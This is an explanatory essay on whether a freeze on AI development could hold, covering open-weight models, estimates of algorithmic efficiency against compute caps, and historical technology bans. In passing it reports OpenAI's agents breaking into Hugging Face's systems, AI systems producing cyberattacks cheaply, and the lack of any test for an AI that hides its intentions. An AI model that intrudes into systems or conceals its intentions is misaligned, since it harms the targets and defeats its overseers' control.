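Just Security argues that a ban on American open releases would probably not slow China and would push users towards Chinese models. Most universities, start-ups and governments cannot train a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend on a closed one, so they will build on whatever is open. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Qwen. Just Security concedes that downloads are not the same as products or revenue.

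Supporters of open models also say the models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which developers need stronger evidence of safety before publishing more capable models.

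An American ban would probably change little about what people can download, as Just Security argues. American companies already keep their strongest models closed, and in May OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b was about 11 points behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on Epoch's index. But that argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish, which is partly up to Beijing. It also applies only to a ban by one country. If the United States and China both agreed to stop training better models, users would have no new Chinese models to switch to.

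### Publishing without a leader

Open weights protect well against losing the AI people already have, but they do much less for someone who fears that a freeze would deprive humanity of new medicines and longer lives. Barnett defined advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. GLM-5.3 scores 28.3 out of 100 on Terminal Bench 3.0, so it is a long way from that. Getting there would take further training. Published weights make that training cheaper to start, but they do not supply the chips, the researchers or a government willing to allow it.

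If the United States froze AI development alone, much would depend on whether Chinese companies kept releasing model weights after they caught up. They have a commercial reason to release them while they are behind. The News International reports that open release made Chinese models popular abroad even though they trailed American ones. A company with the best model can charge for it instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private when the model was within three points of the frontier on Epoch's index, which suggests that companies become less willing to release weights as they approach the top. Beijing might also object to giving away its first lead over the United States.

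Chinese companies might keep publishing their models even after taking the lead, because they would still compete with one another, and one that published could win developers from those that did not. Moonshot promised Kimi K3's weights even though the model had beaten the best American ones in a ranking of front-end coding, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after judging it better than Fable 5 at finding flaws. But both companies still had stronger closed rivals overall. If the new leaders stopped publishing, the capability available to everyone would stay at the level of their last open release while their private models continued to improve.

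## How cheaper training wears down a compute limit

Going beyond the last released models requires training a better one, and the usual proposal for preventing that is a compute cap. But developers get more out of the same computation every year, so a training run of a size that looks harmless when the cap takes effect may produce a frontier model some years later. Estimates of how fast this happens differ so much that a fixed cap could remain effective for two years or several decades.

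### How researchers measure efficiency

If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a model needs a third of the compute to do as well on some test as a model from the year before. The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using tests of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Their formula for a model's error is

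L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. To represent better methods, they let each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, at growth rates g_N and g_D. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years. The best fit was 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

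This estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. In a 2025 paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and other researchers used general tests of ability, which also pick up some gains from later stages. They assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k from a few families of models, calculated b for the rest, and treated the rise in b over time as progress in methods. The result was 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

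The range is wide because the answer depends heavily on k, the number of points that ten times the compute adds to a model's score. Suppose better methods add 7.8 points a year. If k is 10, a year of better methods is equivalent to using about 6 times the compute (10^0.78). If k is 5, it is equivalent to using about 36 times the compute.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it is safe. Scher's measure is slightly different from the others. For a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he measured how fast the least compute used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most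 was 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

Scher calls this catch-up progress because it measures how quickly it becomes cheaper for followers to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Followers know that the level is possible, and they can train on the leader's answers. Developers at the frontier have neither advantage, and Scher does not claim that their progress runs at 60×.

Scher's method is sensitive to outliers. Its rates for single scores ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, and a critic argued in the comments that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. The critic withdrew that claim after Scher removed both models and the median stayed at 16×, though the weighted average fell to 44×. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests. But the critic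 also forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall 13-fold in the year to September 2026. Scher had forecast a 20-fold fall, which matches his overall estimate of 20× a year (range 2× to 200×). He also criticised the 6× estimate because it took k from only 12 models, all of them Meta's.

In a 2026 review of the evidence by one of the researchers behind the 3× and 6× figures, Epoch AI guesses that efficiency grows 10× a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Epoch AI also concedes that a criticism by Parker Whitfill may be devastating. The 2024 paper wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

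### A cap of 10^24 FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose that such a cap took effect when the best model in use had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. A permitted run would then have a 500th of the compute that went into that model. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the gap closes after

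t = ln 500/ln r

years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Rate a year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 5.7 |
| Ho and others, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, one researcher's guess | 10× | 2.7 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× | 2.2 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 60× | 1.5 |

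If Whitfill's correction applied in full, 3× a year would become about 1.13×, and the gap would take 51 years to close.

The cap works until the gap closes, because permitted training can't produce anything better than the models people already have. After that, a legal run could surpass them. The higher rates in the table probably apply only while the gap is closing, when a developer under the cap could train on the answers of the old 5 × 10^26 FLOP model, which a freeze would leave in use. Once the developer's model matched the old one, there would be no better model to copy, so further progress would probably slow to the frontier rate.

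Progress might also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, alone improved training as much as 7.2 times the compute would have. Another discovery of that size would shorten the 5.7 years by 1.8. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about such jumps. Inspectors could see steady progress coming and adjust, but a jump might give little warning.

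### What cheaper chips change

Falling chip prices make a compute cap cheaper to break, though they don't loosen the cap itself, which counts operations. At the 2023 price that Matthew Barnett used, about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs $500 million. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the same person as Matthew Barnett), cites 2024 Epoch AI data in which the compute a dollar buys grows by about 1.3× a year. Combined with methods that improve 3× a year, this cuts the cost of matching the $500 million model by 3.9× a year, to $1 million after a little more than four and a half years.

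Small clusters would become a problem too. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would have to run nonstop for two years to reach 10^24 operations. If training became three times more efficient every year, after five years the same chips could train an equally good model in three days. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster size worth monitoring would shrink threefold every year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

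Matthew Barnett claimed that even if a ban made computing eleven times as expensive, falling prices would undo the increase in about a decade. His arithmetic holds if prices fall by a factor of 1.3 a year, which halves them every 2.6 years and would cancel an elevenfold increase in about nine. A smaller increase disappears sooner. Chinese firms paid around 60% more than American ones for the same compute in 2025 because of sanctions, and the same trend would offset that in under two years. But the 1.3× trend comes from chips on sale by 2024. Demand for AI computing has since outgrown supply, so buyers may not have seen prices fall as fast.

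A bigger weakness in Barnett's argument is that he imagines a ban that raises the price of chips while chips keep improving. Chips improve because companies design new generations and build factories to make them. If a ban stopped new factories, engineers could still get some gains from existing production lines, but there would be little reason to expect prices to keep halving every two or three years. A country outside the ban would have to build its own supply chain, as China has been trying to do. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for advanced AI, though their own treaty would not require that dismantling. Barnett's decade is therefore a fair estimate for a ban that makes chips expensive, but not for one that prevents better chips. Training methods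 could keep improving under either ban.

### Whether better methods need bigger experiments

The rates in the table come from years in which AI companies were also using far more compute. According to Ho and colleagues, the compute in large training runs grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, while better methods had the same effect as a further 22,000-fold increase. Because the two grew together, their effects are hard to separate. A freeze would end the growth in compute. If progress in methods depends on that growth, it would slow too, and a cap would last longer than the table implies.

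The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without some of the main inventions of the past decade and measured how much compute each one saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the inventions they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after allowing for better data and other things they did not test, they could explain only about a 76-fold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

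They then varied the size of the models and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a better level, it needed 29 times as much. This happens because error falls with compute at a different rate in each design. If the reducible part of the error falls as C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, with q larger than p, then the gain from switching grows in proportion to

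C^(1 − p/q)

If p is two-thirds of q, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain ten times as large, without anybody inventing anything.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more at larger scale. By this account, much of what looked like a stream of discoveries was a few discoveries that became more useful as compute budgets grew. The apparent rate also depends on the starting point. A series of ever larger modern models appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

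If this is right, a cap would stop much of the measured progress by keeping training runs the same size. The 76-fold gain at small scale over eleven years is roughly 1.5× a year. At that pace, the 500-fold gap in the example would take 16 years to close instead of 5.7.

However, the largest of these experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about large models depend on extending the trend by some five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out most of what developers do with data. Epoch AI reports an argument by Beren Millidge that better data, much of it written by other models, explains most of the gains. DistilBERT, an early model trained to copy a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Capabilities have also risen recently without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain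 by better data than by scale. A compute cap would do little to stop developers from improving their data.

Peter Barnett estimated how much compute researchers used in the original experiments behind 36 inventions that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a 25,000th of the 10^24 cap, on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the inventions needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing them could still take many chips at once. He found that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a legal limit set at the compute used for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or at eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow research dramatically.

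This partly supports Matthew Barnett's picture of small teams improving algorithms without large resources. The papers may leave out many experiments that failed, and many leave out later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model, which often take much more compute. The compute used to develop new inventions has also been growing 2.5× a year. On that trend, the typical invention of 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might begin to hinder research. It is difficult to say by how much, because researchers with less compute would presumably learn to use it more carefully.

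The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The transformer took little compute to invent, but its full advantage appeared only in large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues suggest that other methods could do worse in small models and better in large ones. Under a cap, researchers could still come up with ideas but could not test which of them work in models above the cap. Progress below the cap would probably continue more slowly. Untested ideas and unused chips would accumulate, and both would be available to a covert project or to developers once the freeze ended.

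### What a training cap does not count

Most proposals for caps date from a time when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that laws that assume this will miss much of what now makes models better, such as letting them reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved on mathematics and science tests by as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. If a cap counted only pretraining, one more gain of that size would equal about two years of progress at 3× a year.

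Lawmakers could also count the later stages of training, and would need to, because reinforcement learning uses a growing share of the leading companies' compute. Counting the compute used to produce training data is harder. When a large model generates the examples a small model is trained on, published figures for the small model usually leave out the compute the large one used. A law that counted the same way would let a developer use any amount of compute to generate training data for a model just under the cap.

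Compute used to run a model is not training compute. Scher compares two models from Alibaba that came out about seven and a half months apart. The later one took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests, but it cost more to run because it wrote far more text to reach each answer. Part of the saving in training was therefore a cost shifted from the developer to the user. The higher running cost limits how widely people can use such gains, since a country with few chips could not run long reasoning for millions of users, but it limits dangerous uses much less. Scher cites a study in which AI systems produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and he thinks costs like that would stop hardly anyone.

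### When AI does the research

During a freeze, existing AI systems could still do research on better training methods. Economists of AI use a number, r, for the returns to research. Each doubling of total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. In the example of the 10^24 cap, a 500-fold gain would take 500 times the effort to date if r is 1, about 22 times if r is 2, and 250,000 times if r is 0.5. By the same formula, efficiency can keep tripling every year only if research effort keeps growing by a steady percentage. The number of human researchers would probably stop growing during a freeze, so AI would have to supply the increase.

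Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Above 1, AI that fully automated the research could improve itself faster and faster. Epoch AI notes that many of the estimates assume efficiency grows only 3× a year, and that a higher rate would raise r. But they also attribute to researchers some gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for that would lower r. The reviewer came to think a runaway acceleration less likely than before, though still possible. A cap would make it less likely still, if large experiments are as important as Gundlach's results suggest.

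Scher and colleagues conclude that a compute cap is much easier to defend if it begins before AI can do a substantial part of AI research than if it begins a few years later. Once AI can do that much, it could speed up the search for efficient algorithms enough to make up for limits on hardware, and governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

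### How far the trend can run

These calculations all assume a fixed cap. Governments could lower it as methods improve or limit the research that improves them, but the estimates are little help in judging how long either policy would last. If training efficiency tripled every year, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds a year to keep pace. After ten years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have fallen to 1.7 × 10^19, which a single H100 could perform in under five hours. Regulators would then be policing personal computers, much as Alexander predicted.

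That conclusion assumes the trend continues over a range where nobody has observed it. Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and warn that recent inventions might bring little or no benefit to much smaller models. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that extremely small models could ever match much larger ones.

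## Earlier technology bans and the states that stayed out

No government has yet capped the compute used to train AI, so nobody knows how such a cap would hold up over decades. But governments have banned or restricted many other technologies, usually with some countries staying out. Four questions about each case are relevant to an AI freeze: who stayed out, whether they continued with the technology, whether the ban then collapsed, and whether the countries that kept it were worse off for it.

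### Nuclear tests

The closest precedent for a mutual freeze lasted less than three years. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They signed no agreement to stop, and no inspectors checked that they had. France, which was still building its first bomb, took no part and exploded four in the Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and gave the French tests as one of its reasons. It then set off more than 50 bombs in a little over two months, including the most powerful in history. A series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union had almost certainly been getting ready during the negotiations. The United States, which had declared at the end of 1959 that it was free to resume, tested underground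 within two weeks of the first Soviet test but did not start a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

That pause had most of the weaknesses in Gan's model, including secret preparation and a slow response. The breach still did little harm to the United States, which had a much larger arsenal that a few months of extra testing could not offset. An AI pause would be more fragile only if a few months' lead is worth more in AI than it was in bomb design in 1961.

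In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because aircraft and ground stations could detect the debris of a test from thousands of miles away. France and China refused to join. France exploded more than 40 bombs over its Pacific territory between 1966 and 1974, and China more than 20 in its western desert between 1964 and 1980. No signatory returned to atmospheric testing in response. The superpowers were far ahead of both countries and could continue testing underground. France moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, and no country has tested above ground since 1980.

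France and China stayed out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the treaty survived. However, it only limited where countries could test, and it did little to slow weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and their warheads kept improving. An AI freeze would be much more demanding because it would have to stop development itself.

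Later treaties came closer to a halt. According to *More on nuclear treaties*, a reader's letter to a physics magazine, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons but did not ratify the agreement until 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Of its 187 signatories, 177 have ratified it, but it has never come into force. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since it opened for signature.

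The great powers have refrained from testing nuclear weapons for about 30 years without a treaty in force, while monitoring one another. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had directed the United States to resume testing, after a moratorium that began in 1992. In *A new nuclear arms race?*, Rademaker, a former American assistant secretary of state for arms control, took this to mean that the country would match what others were already doing. If that reading is correct, suspicion of a rival can endanger even a restraint that has lasted a generation.

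### Cloning, edited embryos and the ozone layer

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, and within a few years dozens of countries had banned using cloning to create babies. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. Thirty-four states voted against it, many because they wanted to go on cloning embryos for research. The US Congress never passed a ban, although some US states did. Nobody has shown that a cloned person exists.

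Countries have given up very little through this restraint, because few people want a cloned child and those who cannot conceive have other treatments. The procedure is also dangerous. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 got two surviving animals from 79 implanted embryos. The ban has therefore faced little pressure from people trying to get round it.

Editing embryos' genes in ways that later generations inherit has put more strain on the rules. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese regulations already forbade such editing. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. No country has since set up its own programme of heritable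 editing.

The breach came from one ambitious man, not from the Chinese state, which enforced a norm it shared with its rivals even while spending heavily to lead in biotechnology. But edited babies offered the state no military or commercial advantage, only embarrassment. The authorities learned of the breach late, and the world learned of it because he told everyone. Someone who wanted to keep an edited child secret might have managed it for years.

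Biologists have also paused research and later resumed it. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off from certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and two years later the US government replaced the halt with safety rules. In 2014 the same government stopped funding research that could make some viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the halt in 2017 after setting up a review process. Matthew Barnett compared these short moratoriums with ones that became bans, such as those on cloning. One difference is that many scientists wanted to resume the DNA and virus work and could propose rules for doing it, whereas hardly anyone wanted to clone people. AI companies would want to resume their work and have a great deal of money, so a pause would be less likely to become permanent unnoticed. However, the biologists could write rules for containing a microbe,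 while nobody yet has an accepted test for an AI that hides its intentions.

The ban that did most to end a profitable technology was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which obliged its members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and to stop trading in them with countries that had not joined. Manufacturers used these chemicals, which damage the ozone layer, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. China and India stayed out until the early 1990s, when they joined after richer members had set up a fund to pay for the switch and given poorer members ten extra years to phase out the chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

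Chemical companies had substitutes for the banned CFCs that did the same job at a somewhat higher price, so nobody had to do without refrigerators. Even so, some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since about 2012, and a year later others traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. It had taken about six years to detect the rise, although the gas was reaching monitoring stations the whole time.

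### When one country stops alone

Germany's exit from nuclear power is the clearest case of unilateral restraint. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany imposed a three-month moratorium that became a full phase-out, and its last three reactors closed in April 2023. China also suspended approvals of new plants after Fukushima, but resumed them in 2012. It had 13 reactors running at the time of the accident and now has well over 50. Germany's phase-out did not slow China's expansion, and went ahead despite it.

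Germany lost money and lives by rejecting nuclear power. AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies how AI might develop, lists similar cases in a table called *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It estimates that countries which rejected nuclear power each gave up between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year, mostly because coal pollutes the air. These ranges cover a group of countries, and the figures for Germany alone could lie anywhere in them. The losses were spread over millions of electricity bills and deaths that nobody could attribute to the policy, and Germany could import power from its neighbours, including France, which has many reactors.

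European limits on genetically modified (GM) crops have lasted longer. Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay broke trade rules. The EU has resumed approving GM crops for import, but European farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 member states have been free to ban cultivation, and more than half have. Farmers elsewhere, mainly in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, now plant GM crops on about 200 million hectares, and European farmers feed imported GM soya to their animals.

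Europe also lost talent. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because Europeans would not accept its products. Nora Belrose predicted the same kind of migration among AI researchers. Europe's loss was slow, hurt nobody's security, and put no government under pressure to change course. EU negotiators did not agree to loosen the rules until December 2025, and then only for plants bred with newer gene-editing methods.

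A national freeze can therefore last for decades without stopping the technology elsewhere. In both cases trade made the freeze easier to keep, since Europeans could import what they refused to produce. Users in a country that froze AI training could likewise rent foreign models. But an American government would probably be less willing to depend on Chinese models than Europe has been to depend on Brazilian soya.

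American nuclear power shows a slower effect. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold increase in the cost of building American plants to safety regulation. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant share each time total production doubles. Nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants and engineers lost the chance to learn by building. Plants then stayed expensive, which further discouraged construction. AI companies also learn from customers, so a freeze that left existing models in use would take away less of their learning than a halt in construction takes from nuclear engineers.

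### Cheating on weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not stop the Soviet Union, which had helped write it, from developing biological weapons. President Nixon had unilaterally ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention had come into force.

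The convention had no inspectors, so this case is weak evidence about a treaty that does. But it shows that a great power can hide a large project for 17 years when the work resembles ordinary research. That is far longer than the window of almost seven months that a leader needs, in Gan's example, to discover an AI breakout and respond. Still, the ban did not collapse, and the United States did not restart its programme despite its suspicions. It had given up a weapon it did not need, because nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. A country that fell behind a covert AI project might have no equivalent deterrent.

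The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 did better, with inspectors to check that members did not divert nuclear material to bombs. Five states had tested bombs by then, and the treaty let them keep theirs while other members promised never to build any. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes as members but never completed a weapon. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991.

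Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Many of the states that gave up were rich enough to continue. The states that stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bring it down, and almost all its members have stayed. However, Ferguson (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the regime that grew up around the treaty is now at risk of unravelling.

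### What the nuclear record says about AI

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Gerald Monroe and David Manheim drew opposite conclusions from the history of nuclear weapons. Monroe argued that a pause was impossible because many countries had built the bomb. Manheim replied that some arms treaties had succeeded and that fewer countries have the bomb than would have it without international cooperation. He also cited the bans on CFCs and human cloning. According to Astral Codex Ten, Monroe later convinced Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder than Manheim had argued. Manheim still denied that it would require a string of extremely improbable events, since he expects countries to want to preserve the status quo.

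Both men are right about the number of nuclear states, but they disagree about how much failure a ban can withstand. The NPT can survive a tenth nuclear power because the other nine still deter it. An AI freeze meant to prevent a dangerous system fails as soon as anyone builds one, and by that standard even the NPT's good record would fall well short. A freeze meant to buy time, or to keep a rival from gaining too much, could withstand some late and limited cheating.

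The Washington Free Beacon's 2026 essay *The Perils of Pausing AI* supports Monroe's view. It counts five nuclear states when the treaty was ratified and four more since. The count is a little unfair, because Israel had almost certainly built its first bombs before the treaty opened for signature. The essay's better argument is that American power, not the treaty, stopped proliferation. Most American allies decided against the bomb because they believed the United States would defend them. Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and the same uncertainty is why most South Koreans now want a bomb and Japanese politicians openly discuss the role of nuclear weapons in their country's defence.

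If this is correct, it weakens the case for a treaty that relies on signatures but strengthens the case for a freeze that Washington and Beijing both want. Together they would have more influence over other countries' chips than the United States had over other countries' uranium. This does not help with the harder problem of who would restrain the two of them. The NPT never required the nuclear powers to give up anything they valued, and after more than half a century they still have not kept their promise to negotiate disarmament.

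The essay adds that it is already too late to restrict AI, because Chinese hackers have used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites and no sensible leader would give up good tools for cyber defence. That is an objection to a rollback, since governments in a freeze would keep their existing defensive tools, though they could not train better models to improve them.

Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He wants the United States and China to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to set up a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic forces, around 1970, and argues that China should want talks sooner because it is behind and afraid of how the United States might use its lead. But if Chinese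 leaders reason as Soviet leaders did, they will want to catch up first.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither side broke the limit in any important way, but both fitted missiles with several warheads each, and the American stock of strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. Countries could likewise obey a cap on FLOP while better algorithms kept increasing the capabilities it was meant to limit.

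### Why competition between states defeats suppression

Historians of technology often argue that rulers can suppress an invention only where no rival can take it up. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that political fragmentation protected innovation in Europe because inventors driven out by one government could go to another. His book *The Lever of Riches* (1990) repeats a story that Danzig's city council had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned in 1579, and that the loom reappeared in the Netherlands about 25 years later. The drowning may be legend, but ribbon looms did spread despite bans by several cities. Imperial China, by contrast, had a single government that could stop the development of a technology throughout the empire.

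In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr applies the argument to ideas as well as machines. Thinkers who offended one ruler could move or publish elsewhere. Galileo, under house arrest in Italy, had his last major book printed in Leiden. Mokyr also says that fragmentation was not enough, and that scholars across Europe had to read and criticise one another's work so that an idea suppressed in one place could survive in another.

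The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument about the whole world in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He asks whether technological progress could stop for a very long time. The main cause he considers is shrinking populations, which would supply fewer researchers. He argues that even if most societies stagnated, one that kept growing would eventually account for most of the world economy, so lasting global stagnation would require every society to stagnate.

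This is the most general form of the claim that no freeze could last, and it counts against a permanent one. But the process it describes is slow. A country with 1% of the world economy that grew two percentage points a year faster than the rest would need about 230 years to become as large as all the others together. A freeze could last for decades, or even a century, before such a country mattered much. Barnett expects AI to put one country ahead far sooner, but that country would first have to be able to build advanced AI.

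Europe's rulers faced many rivals, and a loom or a book was cheap to copy. Few states could build frontier AI today, and those that could depend on the same few chip suppliers. If the United States and China both stopped, Mokyr's mechanism would have little effect until someone else could make the hardware. Its effect would grow again as costs fell and more states could enter. There are also fewer distinct policies than states, because governments copy one another. Biologists in almost every country, for example, rejected human cloning at about the same time without any world government telling them to.

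### Technologies that people chose not to build

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people who fear dangerous AI should at least consider trying to stop anyone from building it, instead of or alongside building a safer version first. Her organisation, AI Impacts, looked for past cases of restraint in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The project excludes inventions that people dropped because they did not work or were unprofitable.

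The organisation's researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three technologies in detail: nuclear power, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Spraying particles might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and environmental groups have stopped most experiments, then cited the lack of experiments as a reason to hold back. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers carried out the first such COVID-19 trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

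AI Impacts finds two reasons for this restraint that could also apply to an AI freeze. Officials take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so they have an incentive to refuse. Scientific communities are also small enough for a few respected people to enforce a taboo or end it. In 2006, the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, and the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. The restraint had lasted three decades, partly because nobody prominent had spoken up against it.

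AI Impacts itself raises the main doubt about these cases, which is whether anyone was strongly tempted. Society would gain trillions of dollars from a cooler planet, but no company could collect that money. Pfizer had little to gain from selling its vaccine a month earlier. If the gain to any one actor was closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, these cases show only that people resist moderate temptations. AI companies and their investors expect to collect much of the value themselves and have spent accordingly.

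Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, which he says need much more investigation. It includes a proposed bomb with 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built better than those that stayed on paper. Later observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Some of his own examples, however, may overstate restraint. He lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but historians dispute how far the rulers went beyond controlling who could make and own guns. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to their unmanly image, but a reader of his essay suspected that the batteries were not good enough.

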